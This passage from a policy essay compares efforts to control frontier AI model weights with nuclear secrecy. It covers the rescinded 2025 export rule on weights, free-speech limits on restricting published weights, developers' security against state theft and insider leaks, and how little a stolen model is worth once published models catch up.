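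An AI company that keeps everything secret could cause similar problems. Outside experts could not check its safety claims, and rival governments might assume the worst about its progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using AI systems to review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, so that inspectors never see the secrets. Nobody has yet shown that such a reviewer would be reliable, or that the company could not deceive it.

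### The export rule on model weights

The United States briefly tried to control AI model weights by law. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that revised the export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule's aim as spreading the benefits of AI while protecting national security. Companies had 120 days to comply.

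The control covered only closed-weight models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because officials reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could download a better one for free. The control on a given model would therefore lapse once a better model was published. If published models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2026, the rule would have covered a leading model for roughly that long after its release.

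On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. The official in charge of export controls told his staff not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the new administration's reason, that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, and announces other steps to strengthen controls on chips. The department also promised a replacement rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that the department did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain, which left open whether it would cover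 model weights.

We therefore can't tell from this rule whether legal control of weights would work. The licence requirement might have stopped a company from moving its weights to a data centre in an unapproved country, but it would not have stopped a foreign spy from stealing them.

A rule that also covered published weights would affect far more models, but it might violate the First Amendment. American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech. Weights are a less certain case because they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or a set of instructions. An order barring a developer from publishing them would raise the prior restraint question that the *Progressive* case left unsettled. The 2025 rule avoided this problem by exempting published weights.

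Even a valid American law would not bind developers elsewhere. An international agreement could reach more of them, though each participating country would still have to find the copies. A limited precedent dates from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list of controlled items. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls this the closest precedent for controlling a category of software across several countries.

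### Whether a company can keep out a determined state

Without a legal control, protection depends mainly on the developers' own security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says a company probably could not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights. Only the highest is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

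Attackers can get secrets from people as well as computers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher at an American AI company who visits a rival country and cannot leave until he tells officials about confidential work. An employee might also release the weights because they believe everyone should have them. Similarly, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that most of the atomic spies acted from political conviction. Neither higher pay nor better locks would probably have stopped them, since they were motivated by belief and had authorized access.

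Developers can reduce the danger that weights will be copied by giving fewer people access to them. Many researchers need to understand the methods behind a model, but few need a copy of its weights. A company can therefore restrict weights more tightly than insights, because restricting weights slows its research less.

Better security also weakens the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. They say an undiscovered flaw in a messaging program or a phone would be enough to spy on most companies. A company that fixed these weaknesses would be harder to steal from, but foreign governments would also find it harder to see what it was building. They might then demand inspections or plan for the worst.

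### What a thief would still lack

Stealing a model's weights is harder than stealing a sketch of a bomb. A spy can memorise a sketch or copy it onto a few sheets of paper, but the weights take up about a terabyte, and the spy has to get them out of a guarded network. The thief then needs chips and skilled staff to run the model. These requirements would stop many criminals and slow a small state, but they are a much smaller obstacle for a large government that already has an AI industry.

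Stolen weights also lose their value sooner than stolen plutonium, which would still be usable decades later. If published models catch up in four to eight months, the thief has gained only that much time over someone who waited and downloaded an equivalent model for free. In a race between states, even a few months might justify the effort. The thief could also steal the next model, as the Soviet Union kept collecting documents for years.

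For a state in such a race, a single theft is therefore less serious than premise 5 suggests, provided that the developer notices and closes the gap in its security. An old model may be good enough for a group that wants help with one attack. But by the time a model is old, the group may not need to steal it, because a published model of the same ability gives the same help.

The premise is also too broad because some barriers remain. Developers can still guard against copies leaving their networks, and governments can still look for large data centres and limit the supply of chips. But they lose most of the second chance that fissile material offered, which was to count the stock, find a shortage and search for the missing material.
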